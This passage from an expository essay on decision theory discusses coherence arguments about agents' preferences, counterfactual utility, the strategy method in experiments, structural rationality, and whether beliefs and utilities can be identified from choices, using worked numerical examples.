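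Such a person might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. But they can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. They would then keep the album at the second step, without acting against any of their preferences.

A critic objects that this person has no reason to refuse the egg at the second step, because the egg with the dollar is no longer available. Thornley replies that the question is what advanced artificial agents will do, and that they might follow such a rule whether or not rationality requires it. Others think the denial is mostly about words, since the existing theorems clearly concern a kind of coherence.

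Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't settle the question, because it gives every final state a number and so assumes that the agent can compare them all. Thornley's rule also makes choices depend on history. Someone who had the album from the start might swap it for the egg, but someone who had traded the egg and a dollar for the album would refuse. An observer who recorded only what each person held and was offered could see opposite choices in the same situation.

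Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that inconsistency can still matter. In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to evening use only. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the classes. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it wants the user to have both a good membership and money, and weighs the two differently in each deal, then both the program and the people who made it have a reason to change its behaviour.

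Grace also imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. The cars are behaving identically, but the second will probably drive off once the couple resolves the conflict. An agent's internal conflicts can likewise help predict what it will do later, even if some utility function fits everything it has done so far.

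Grace expects agents that resolve such conflicts to stay close to their original preferences. An agent that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting one exact sequence of trades. That makes Shah's strange utility functions unlikely, though not impossible. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure towards consistency is, and says it is unclear what counts as a preference inside an agent. Shah replies that the argument applies only to agents that already care about something, which expected utility theory doesn't guarantee.

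### Utility that depends on what would have happened

Utility functions can depend on even more than the history. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, let utility depend on what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. For a doctor choosing between a standard treatment and a new drug, they write it as

ũ(d; y₀, y₁),

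where d is the treatment the doctor chooses, y₀ is the patient's outcome under the standard treatment and y₁ is the outcome under the drug. Only one of these outcomes actually occurs. A doctor who wants above all to do no harm can use such a function to treat causing a death with the drug as worse than failing to prevent one by withholding it.

Koch and colleagues point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also holds for lotteries over these combinations of a decision and all the potential outcomes, so preferences about them can be consistent. If a further axiom makes the agent indifferent to the outcomes of options it didn't choose, utility depends only on the decision and what actually happens.

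Without that further axiom, an agent's choices may seem inconsistent to an observer who considers only actual outcomes. In one of Koch and colleagues' examples, lottery a gives an equal chance of 2, 4 or 9, lottery b an equal chance of 1, 6 or 8, and lottery c an equal chance of 3, 5 or 7. The agent chooses between two lotteries at a time, and its utility is 1 if its choice pays more than the alternative and 0 if it pays less. If the lotteries are independent, a beats b in five of the nine equally likely cases, b beats c in five, and c beats a in five. The agent therefore chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a.

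No utility function over the amounts alone can produce this cycle. With the larger set of outcomes, the choices no longer form a cycle, because "a when b was the alternative" and "a when c was the alternative" are different options, with expected utilities of 5/9 and 4/9.

Adding an option to the menu can also change the agent's choice between the others. Suppose all three lotteries are available and utility is the number of other lotteries that the chosen one beats. Each lottery then has an expected utility of 5/9 + 4/9 = 1. If the agent also gets a bonus for choosing a from the full menu, it chooses a. But if b is withdrawn, it switches to c, even though c was already available.

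One way to avoid this is to fix a list of lotteries in advance and let utility depend on the results of all of them, including any that aren't currently available. The agent's choices from different menus are then consistent with one ranking, but that ranking can depend on what else is on the list. Suppose the agent can choose only between a, which pays 1 for certain, and b, which pays 1 half the time. It values b at what b pays, but a at 1 minus what a third lottery on the list pays. If the third lottery pays 1 a quarter of the time, a is worth 0.75 on average and the agent prefers it to b, which is worth 0.5. If it pays 1 three-quarters of the time, a is worth 0.25 and the agent prefers b.

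Koch and colleagues use counterfactual utility to explain the Allais paradox. In experiments that Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1979, most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. But most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Dividing both chances of winning by four shouldn't change the choice if people maximise the expected utility of money. Koch and colleagues show that the choices fit if utility is the amount won plus

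1 − exp(−λr),

where r is the amount won minus what the other option would have paid, and λ is, for example, 0.003. The added term is positive when the agent chose the better option and negative when it regrets its choice. The regret has to be very strong, however. With λ = 0.003, winning nothing when the other option would have paid $4,000 lowers utility as much as losing about $163,000.

Critics argue that counterfactual utility can recommend absurd choices. Gelman and Mikhaeil give the example of Russian roulette with a choice between a 1/6 and a 1/7 chance of death. Suppose utility is 1 if the player survives the riskier option and would have died with the safer one, 1/2 in the reverse case, and 0 otherwise. If the two outcomes are independent, the riskier option has an expected utility of 5/42 and the safer one 3/42. Koch and colleagues reply that the same utilities could make sense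 for a judge deciding whether to impose bail, who may think it worse to cause a new offence by intervening than to fail to prevent one. The theorem shows only that such preferences can be consistent, not that they are reasonable in a particular case.

Even someone who knows their own counterfactual utility function may be unable to calculate its expected value. Suppose the survival rate is 50% with a drug and 50% without it. The drug might make no difference to anyone, or it might save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have lived. A trial would give the same results in both cases, because each patient either receives the drug or doesn't. If a life saved by the drug counts as 1, a death caused by it as −2, and everything else as 0, then giving everyone the drug has an expected utility per patient of 0 in the first case and ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −0.5 in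 the second.

Koch and Imai proved in an earlier paper that this problem disappears only if utility is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome of a single treatment. When there are two treatments, such a function ranks policies for a given population in the same order as some utility function that does not depend on what would have happened under the other treatment.

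## Eliciting counterfactual choices, and what they show about preference

An experimenter can ask people what they would do in situations that may never arise, and can give them a reason to think about their answers by letting the answers affect what they earn. A clinical trial, by contrast, can't show how a patient would have fared under the treatment they didn't get.

### The strategy method

Experimental economists use the strategy method, in which each subject states a move in advance for every point where they might have to act. The experimenter then carries out the moves that apply. Under the direct-response method, subjects choose when their turn comes, after seeing what has happened. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, trace the strategy method to a 1967 article by Reinhard Selten. His subjects first learned a game by playing it directly,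 then wrote complete strategies, which they could discuss and revise. In the simpler version that Brandts and Charness survey, subjects just state their choices.

The strategy method can produce far more data than direct play. In a game that Charness and Rabin studied in 2002, the first player could end the game with 550 points for each player or pass the decision to a responder. The responder could then give the first player 750 and keep 375, or give both players 400. Only five of the 66 first players passed. The strategy method recorded what all 66 responders would do if given the decision, whereas direct play would have recorded only five choices.

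These responders had a reason to answer carefully because they didn't know whether the first player had passed. An agent alone in the tree from the first section has no such reason if it is going to take A, because its answer about B and C will never matter. An experimenter can fix this by asking several questions, drawing one at random and carrying out only that answer. Suppose an agent with U has to choose between each pair of A, B and C, and each question is equally likely to be drawn. Choosing B over C raises its expected utility by 1/3 × 6 = 2. Each answer affects only its own term in the sum, so an agent that maximises expected utility does best to answer every question as if it were the only one. Its answer about B and C therefore shows how it would choose at the second point of the tree, provided it doesn't care whether it got there by passing up A.

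### Do people do what they said they would?

Brandts and Charness found 29 comparisons of direct play and the strategy method. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed a difference and nine gave mixed results. Some of the comparisons used small samples, so they could easily have missed a difference. In one of the mixed comparisons, 8 of 19 responders cooperated in direct play and 5 of 19 under the strategy method, a gap that chance could explain.

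The clearest differences concern punishment. In one of Brandts and Charness's own experiments, one player announced a move and then made one, and a second player could pay to punish an unfavourable move. When the first player had lied, 56% of second players punished in direct play, but only 28% did under the strategy method. When the first player had been honest, the figures were 27% and 12%. Brosig and colleagues found a larger gap in a game where punishment was cheap. After seeing a selfish move, 42% of responders punished it, but none committed to doing so in advance. Responders can also be less generous under the strategy method. In Casari and Cason's trust game, they returned an average of 12.6 units in direct play and 7.4 under the strategy method.

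The strategy method seems more reliable for comparing conditions than for estimating how often people do something. Lying roughly doubled the rate of punishment under both the strategy method and direct play, and Brandts and Charness found no treatment effect that appeared only under the strategy method.

People also depart from their own stated strategies. Offerman and colleagues had subjects both make choices and submit a strategy in a game about cooperation between generations. Three of 31 choices contradicted the subject's strategy. When the experimenters recommended a strategy that punished any failure to cooperate, eight of 30 did, mostly because subjects adopted the harsh strategy and then relented.

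### How asking can change the choice

Standard game theory predicts that the two methods produce the same choices. Alvin Roth objected in 1995 that having to submit a whole strategy makes people think about each decision differently than if they could concentrate on the decisions that arise. For instance, anger at a selfish move may be weaker when the move is only a possibility.

Chen and Schonger, in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*, point out that the strategy method and direct play are equivalent only for the game defined by the money payoffs. Subjects play for utility, and a decision at one point can affect their utility at another. Suppose a responder likes to think of herself as fair. Under the strategy method, if she has promised to return a lot after a generous move, she may feel free to return nothing after a mean one. In direct play she would face only one of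 these moves and couldn't balance one answer against the other. Her choices could therefore differ between the two methods even though her utility function was the same, because she also cares about her other answers.

Committing in advance can change the choices even of someone who cares only about money. In the entry game, a soft incumbent that is sure the entrant will stay out could submit "fight", although it would accommodate if it saw a new shop open. An experimenter who relied on the submitted strategy would wrongly conclude that this incumbent would rather fight than accommodate.

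### Betting on what won't happen

Beliefs at unreached points are even harder to observe than choices. *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games* (Siniscalchi, 2022) explains why with a game between Ann and Bob. Ann first decides whether to stay out, which gives both players 2, or come in. If she comes in, they each choose a place to meet without knowing the other's choice. If both choose Ann's favourite, she gets 3 and he gets 1. If both choose Bob's, she gets 1 and he gets 3. If they choose differently, both get nothing. In one equilibrium, both would choose Bob's favourite if Ann came in, so she stays out.

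Suppose an experimenter wants to check that Bob would expect Ann to choose his favourite place if she came in. The experimenter could offer him a bet on her choice once she was in, but she never comes in. Asking for his beliefs at the start and updating them doesn't work either, because he assigns zero probability to her coming in. To check what Ann expects of Bob, the experimenter could offer her a bet at the start. But Ann knows she will stay out and nobody will settle the bet, so she has no reason to bet according to her beliefs.

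Sequential rationality, the requirement behind sequential equilibrium, is therefore hard to test, because whether a choice meets it depends on beliefs like these. Siniscalchi's alternative, structural rationality, gives players a reason in advance to care about points they don't expect to reach. It starts from a player's beliefs about the others at each point where the player might move. A perturbation of these beliefs is a sequence of probability distributions p₁, p₂, … over the others' strategies. Every distribution gives a positive probability to the others' allowing play to reach each such point, and the beliefs it implies there approach the player's actual beliefs. A strategy s is structurally rational if there is some perturbation for which

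U(s, pₖ) ≥ U(t, pₖ) for every strategy t and every k,

where U is the player's expected payoff.

In one of Siniscalchi's examples, Ann can stop and get 2, or continue. Bob can then stop, which also gives her 2, or continue and let her choose between 4 and 3. Ann is sure that Bob would stop, so she expects 2 either way, and sequential rationality allows her to stop at once. Structural rationality requires her to continue and plan to take the 4, because if Bob continues with any probability ε above zero, she gets 2 + 2ε on average. Structural rationality resembles trembling-hand perfection, but it doesn't commit players to one theory of how surprises arise. Different perturbations of the same beliefs can justify different strategies.

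Bets made in advance can now reveal beliefs. In the meeting game, suppose Bob can choose between a bet that pays 1 if Ann comes in and goes to his favourite place, and a payment of 0.8 if she comes in at all. He thinks that if she came in, she would choose his favourite with probability 0.9. If ε is the probability that she comes in, the bet is worth 0.9ε and the payment 0.8ε, so he takes the bet however small ε is. If ε were zero, both would be worth nothing, so his choice wouldn't reveal his belief.

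Siniscalchi's design lets the experimenter settle Ann's bet on Bob even if she stays out, because Bob reports his choice of meeting place beforehand. All players choose their bets and report the strategies they intend to follow. The experimenter then picks one player at random to play the game and carries out the others' reported strategies. The others get a fixed payment. The selected player gets one of three prizes with equal probability: the payoff from the game, the result of the bet, or a small bonus for having played as reported. Bob has a reason to report honestly because he thinks Ann might come in, and a false report could then cost him the bonus. He doesn't have to commit to the strategy he reports, which avoids one problem with the ordinary strategy method.

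This design can't show what Ann herself would do after coming in. If she stays out, her play is consistent with either choice of meeting place, so she gets the bonus whichever one she reports. Structural rationality covers surprises from other players, but not a player's own slips. An agent alone in the tree could therefore plan to take A at the first point and C at the second, and still be structurally rational with utility function U. To learn its choice between B and C, the experimenter would have to remove A or use a random draw.

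The design also assumes that subjects are structurally rational, because someone who treats an unexpected event as impossible has no reason to bet carefully on what would follow it. Siniscalchi reports that structural rationality is the weakest condition of this kind that lets an observer identify both beliefs and utilities.

### Trading probability against utility

Even if experimenters overcame these problems and learned every choice an agent would make, including in situations it never meets, they might still be unable to determine its utility function. In most of the earlier examples, the observer knew the relevant probabilities. When the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, the observer has to infer both beliefs and utilities from the same choices.

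The forum post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two donors who fund AI alignment research. April thinks the research has a 10% chance of working, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. Autumn thinks the chance is 0.001%, and that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Both assign the research an expected value of a billion lives, so according to the post, behaviour alone can't distinguish them.

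That is true of this donation but not of every choice they could make. Suppose that saving a life is worth the same to them whether or not the research works, and that each can either save one person for certain or save 100 people only if the research works. April would choose the second option, because by her estimate it saves ten people on average. Autumn would save the one person, because by her estimate the second option saves only a thousandth of a person on average.

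Such bets stop working if the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world. Suppose Ruth thinks rain is as likely as dry weather, and a dollar is worth 1 to her in either. Omar thinks the chance of rain is only 1/3, but a dollar is worth 2 to him in the rain, when he needs taxis, and 1 when it is dry. If a bet pays r dollars in the rain and d dollars otherwise, its expected utility is

½r + ½d for Ruth, and ⅓ × 2r + ⅔d = ⅔(r + d) for Omar.

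Omar's number is always 4/3 of Ruth's, so they rank all bets the same way. In the table, one bet pays $6 if it rains and $4 otherwise, and the other pays nothing if it rains and $9 otherwise.

| | Chance of rain | Value of a dollar in the rain | Value of a dollar when dry | Bet paying 6 or 4 | Bet paying 0 or 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Omar | 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 6.67 | 6 |

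Ruth and Omar also make the same choices after seeing new evidence. Suppose both see a forecast that is twice as likely before dry weather as before rain. Ruth's probability of rain falls to 1/3 and Omar's to 1/5. The first and second bets are then worth 4.67 and 6 to Ruth, and 5.6 and 7.2 to Omar, so they both switch to the second bet.

### State-dependence and act-dependence

In 1954, Leonard Savage gave axioms for preferences among acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. If an agent satisfies them, some probabilities and utilities reproduce its preferences by expected utility. The usual statement of the theorem adds that the probabilities are unique, and that the utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, stresses that this uniqueness depends on assuming that each outcome has the same utility in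 every state. Without that assumption, we can replace the probabilities p with any others, q, that are positive in every state, as long as we adjust the utility of each outcome x in each state s to

vₛ(x) = (p(s)/q(s)) × u(x).

The product q(s)vₛ(x) then equals p(s)u(x), so the expected utility of every act stays the same. Omar's utilities are these adjusted utilities multiplied by 4/3.

One could therefore describe all agents who satisfy Savage's axioms as having the same beliefs, for instance that all states are equally likely, and attribute every difference between them to their utilities. We can't even tell from an agent's choices which states they think are possible. If someone ignores what would happen to their money in an earthquake, they may think an earthquake is impossible, or they may think it's possible but expect not to care about money if it happened.

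Baccelli points out that the ambiguity affects beliefs more than desires. Within each state, Ruth and Omar agree on which outcomes are better and how the gaps between outcomes compare. The only states in which choices reveal nothing about desires are those the agent treats as impossible.

An observer could tell Ruth from Omar by asking each to suppose that rain and dry weather were equally likely, and to choose between $6 if it rains and $9 if it is dry. Ruth would value these at 3 and 4.5 and choose the $9. Omar would value them at 6 and 4.5 and choose the $6. But Omar doesn't believe these odds, and evidence that convinced him of them would also change Ruth's beliefs. The observer therefore has to trust that Omar can work out what he would choose if he believed something else.

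Baccelli adds a less familiar possibility, act-dependence, in which probabilities and utilities vary with the chosen act. For example, a manager who works harder may make high profits more likely but dislike the effort. If only the probabilities varied with the act, the manager's choices would generally violate Savage's axioms. When the utilities vary as well, the two effects can cancel out.

In Baccelli's example, act f pays 49, 25 or 1 in three states, and act g pays 2, 2 or 32. If the states have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and utility equals the amount of money, f is worth 25 and g is worth 8. Now suppose instead that choosing f changes the probabilities to 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35 and makes utility the square root of the amount. The expected utility of f is then

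(12 × 7 + 17 × 5 + 6 × 1)/35 = 5,

which is the square root of 25, so f is still worth a sure 25. Suppose also that choosing g changes the probabilities to 0, 1/2 and 1/2 and makes utility the base-2 logarithm of the amount. Its expected utility is (1 + 5)/2 = 3, the logarithm of 8, so g is still worth a sure 8. The same can be done for other acts, so an observer who learned how much every act was worth to the agent couldn't tell which description was right. Act-dependence leaves desires undetermined as well as beliefs, because the shape of the utility function can change from one act to the next.

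Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, find that people with the same utility function can differ in how they value money and risk, even when the odds are known and utility depends only on money. They write the utility of m dollars as u(m) = g(f(m)), where f measures the value of money without risk and g expresses an attitude to risk itself. Suppose two people both have u(m) = 100(1 − e^(−m/100)), so each would exchange an even chance of $200 or nothing for about $57. One may be neutral about risk but value each extra dollar less than the last, while the other may value all dollars equally but dislike risk.

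A second good can distinguish these two people if its amount doesn't affect how they gamble with money. Measured in units of that good, the first $100 and the next $100 are each worth 100 to the person who values all dollars equally, but about 63 and 23 to the other person. Two people who agree on every lottery over money may therefore disagree when more kinds of outcome are available.

### Preference as a pattern of choice

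Whether Ruth and Omar have different preferences depends on what a preference is. Behaviourists about preference, who include many economists, start from the premise that our evidence about people's preferences comes mainly from their choices. If preferences were something more than choices, attributing one to a person would take an extra inference. Behaviourists therefore take "she prefers X to Y" to mean that she would choose X in certain circumstances where Y was available. They have to include hypothetical choices to meet Hausman's objection from the first section.

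On this view, two utility functions describe the same preferences if they lead to the same choices in every case, actual and hypothetical. U and 2U + 3 are one example. Ruth's and Omar's utility functions are another if the cases include only bets at the odds each of them believes in. A behaviourist who also counts the question about equal odds can distinguish the two, but only by asking what Omar would choose if his beliefs were different.

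The main objection to behaviourism is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, as in the example of King Charles and the two buttons. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado, an observer who concludes that he likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict his next meal badly. Behaviourists can reply that Sam's belief is one of the circumstances of his choice, and that he chooses the green paste when he thinks it is avocado. This gives the right prediction, but the philosopher Francesco Guala objects that it brings back the psychological concepts behaviourists wanted to avoid. Defining beliefs through choices too doesn't solve the problem, because the choices that Ruth and Omar share fit more than one pair of beliefs and utilities.

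Johanna Thoma defends a form of revealed preference theory that accepts beliefs as mental states but leaves out motives. Her example is a woman who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next to stay calm for an important meeting. To represent both choices with one consistent ranking, an economist has to rank options as specific as "tea before an important meeting". Everyday desires, such as a liking for coffee, are less specific, and people seldom form such detailed overall judgements before they choose. Thoma concludes that the preferences in economic models are best understood as patterns in choice.

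Thoma also holds that the description of the options must fit the agent's beliefs and should include any feature that would change the agent's choice if the agent believed it was present. Two people who make the same choices among options described in this way have the same preferences, whatever their motives. Her view seems to allow that Ruth and Omar differ in their beliefs about rain, but not in their preferences.

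Critics ask why the meeting belongs in the description when the colour of the cup doesn't. The obvious answer is that the woman cares about staying calm and doesn't care about the cup, but then the rule relies on motives. Thoma could reply that the rule requires only comparing her choices with and without a meeting, and with different cups. This is a good defence of the rule, but there are endless possible features, and in practice economists would probably need some idea of the woman's motives to know which ones to test.

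### Preference as a cause of choice

Mentalists think preferences are mental states that cause choices. Economists often explain a choice by saying that the person preferred what they chose. Nothing can cause itself, so if such explanations are causal, the preference can't be the choice. Hausman takes a preference to be a comparative evaluation that covers everything the person considers relevant. Franz Dietrich and Christian List identify a preference by how it combines with beliefs and other states to produce choices, whatever the underlying brain processes.

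For Hausman, two utility functions that produce identical choices can still reflect a real difference if they represent different evaluations. Omar thinks a dollar does him more good in the rain, and Ruth doesn't, even if no bet ever reveals this. Dietrich and List can agree if the difference affects the causal role of Ruth's and Omar's mental states, for instance in how they would answer the question about equal odds. Neither view implies that every difference in numbers matters. U and 2U + 3 still represent the same preferences, just as two temperature scales can represent the same temperature.

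Thoma objects that mentalist explanations add little, since "she chose coffee because she preferred coffee" is hardly more informative than "she chose coffee". Mentalists can concede this for a single choice and reply that a utility function explains many choices at once. Suppose an observer sees the woman only on days without meetings and concludes that she always prefers coffee. This conclusion correctly summarises the choices observed, but it is wrong about what produces them, because the same cause would lead her to choose tea before a meeting. The reply works against someone who counts only actual choices, but a behaviourist who also counts hypothetical ones would reject the observer's conclusion too.

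Dekel and Lipman (2009), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, give a more practical reason to care about what lies behind choices. They distinguish a model's predictions from its "story", for example that people form beliefs and then choose what they expect to work out best. A plausible story gives economists more reason to trust the model's predictions about new situations, and it makes the model easier to use. To illustrate the second benefit, Dekel and Lipman imagine a black box that always correctly predicts what an agent would choose from any set of options. Someone designing the best rules for an auction would have to try every possible set of rules on the box, because it doesn't explain why the agent makes those choices.

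They also think evidence other than choices can help predict choices. But they don't require the story to be literally true, so their argument supports using mental descriptions without showing that the mental states exist.

### When two representations say the same thing

Someone who accepts that beliefs and desires are real still has to decide which differences between representations matter, and *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* (Elliott) proposes a test. Constructivists, in Elliott's terms, think that probabilities only represent patterns in an agent's preferences, so they treat any two representations of the same preferences as equivalent. Realists think that probabilities represent credences, or degrees of belief, which exist independently of preferences and help to cause them, so they need another criterion for equivalence.

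Some changes are clearly harmless. Multiplying all of Ruth's probabilities by 10 multiplies her expected utilities by 10 and leaves their order unchanged. A stranger option is to replace each probability p with 10^p, raise it to the power of the utility, and multiply the results instead of adding them. The bet that pays 6 or 4 then scores

(10^0.5)⁶ × (10^0.5)⁴ = 10⁵,

and the bet that pays 0 or 9 scores 10^4.5, so the order is again the same. Elliott compares this with measuring length on a scale where joining two rods multiplies their numbers. Rods of 2 and 3 metres could have lengths of 10² and 10³, and the joined rod would have a length of 10⁵. The new numbers describe the same rods.

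Elliott's test requires a fixed rule that converts each number in one representation into a number in the other. The rule must also preserve how credences and utilities vary independently and combine to determine preferences. The rule for Ruth's probabilities passes, but no such rule turns her utilities into Omar's, because her value of 1 for a dollar would have to become both 2 and 1. Elliott therefore counts state-dependent utility as a different psychology, even when it produces the same preferences.

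Another of Elliott's examples is harder to classify. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in dry weather, and an attitude to risk that makes it weigh 0.6 as if it were 0.5. This agent ranks bets as Ruth does. If Ruth's probability of 1/2 represents only her credence, the agent's psychology differs from hers. If it combines her credence and her attitude to risk, the new description is a more detailed account of how someone might come to act on a probability of 1/2. Elliott concludes that the detailed description still contains more information than the original.

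A constructivist can object that if Ruth and Omar make the same choices among bets, nothing makes it true that one of them believes rain is less likely than the other does. Elliott, a realist, can answer this objection because he identifies credences by their normal role in relation to evidence as well as behaviour. For example, someone whose only evidence is that it rained on half of all similar days is more likely to have Ruth's beliefs than Omar's.

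The test still relies on judgement about how the parts of two theories correspond. Elliott concedes that state-dependent utility might count as equivalent to the ordinary kind under artificial correspondences, but dismisses these as formal curiosities unless someone can make sense of them. A constructivist could reply that choices don't determine which correspondences make sense, so the test assumes some of the psychological structure it is supposed to identify.
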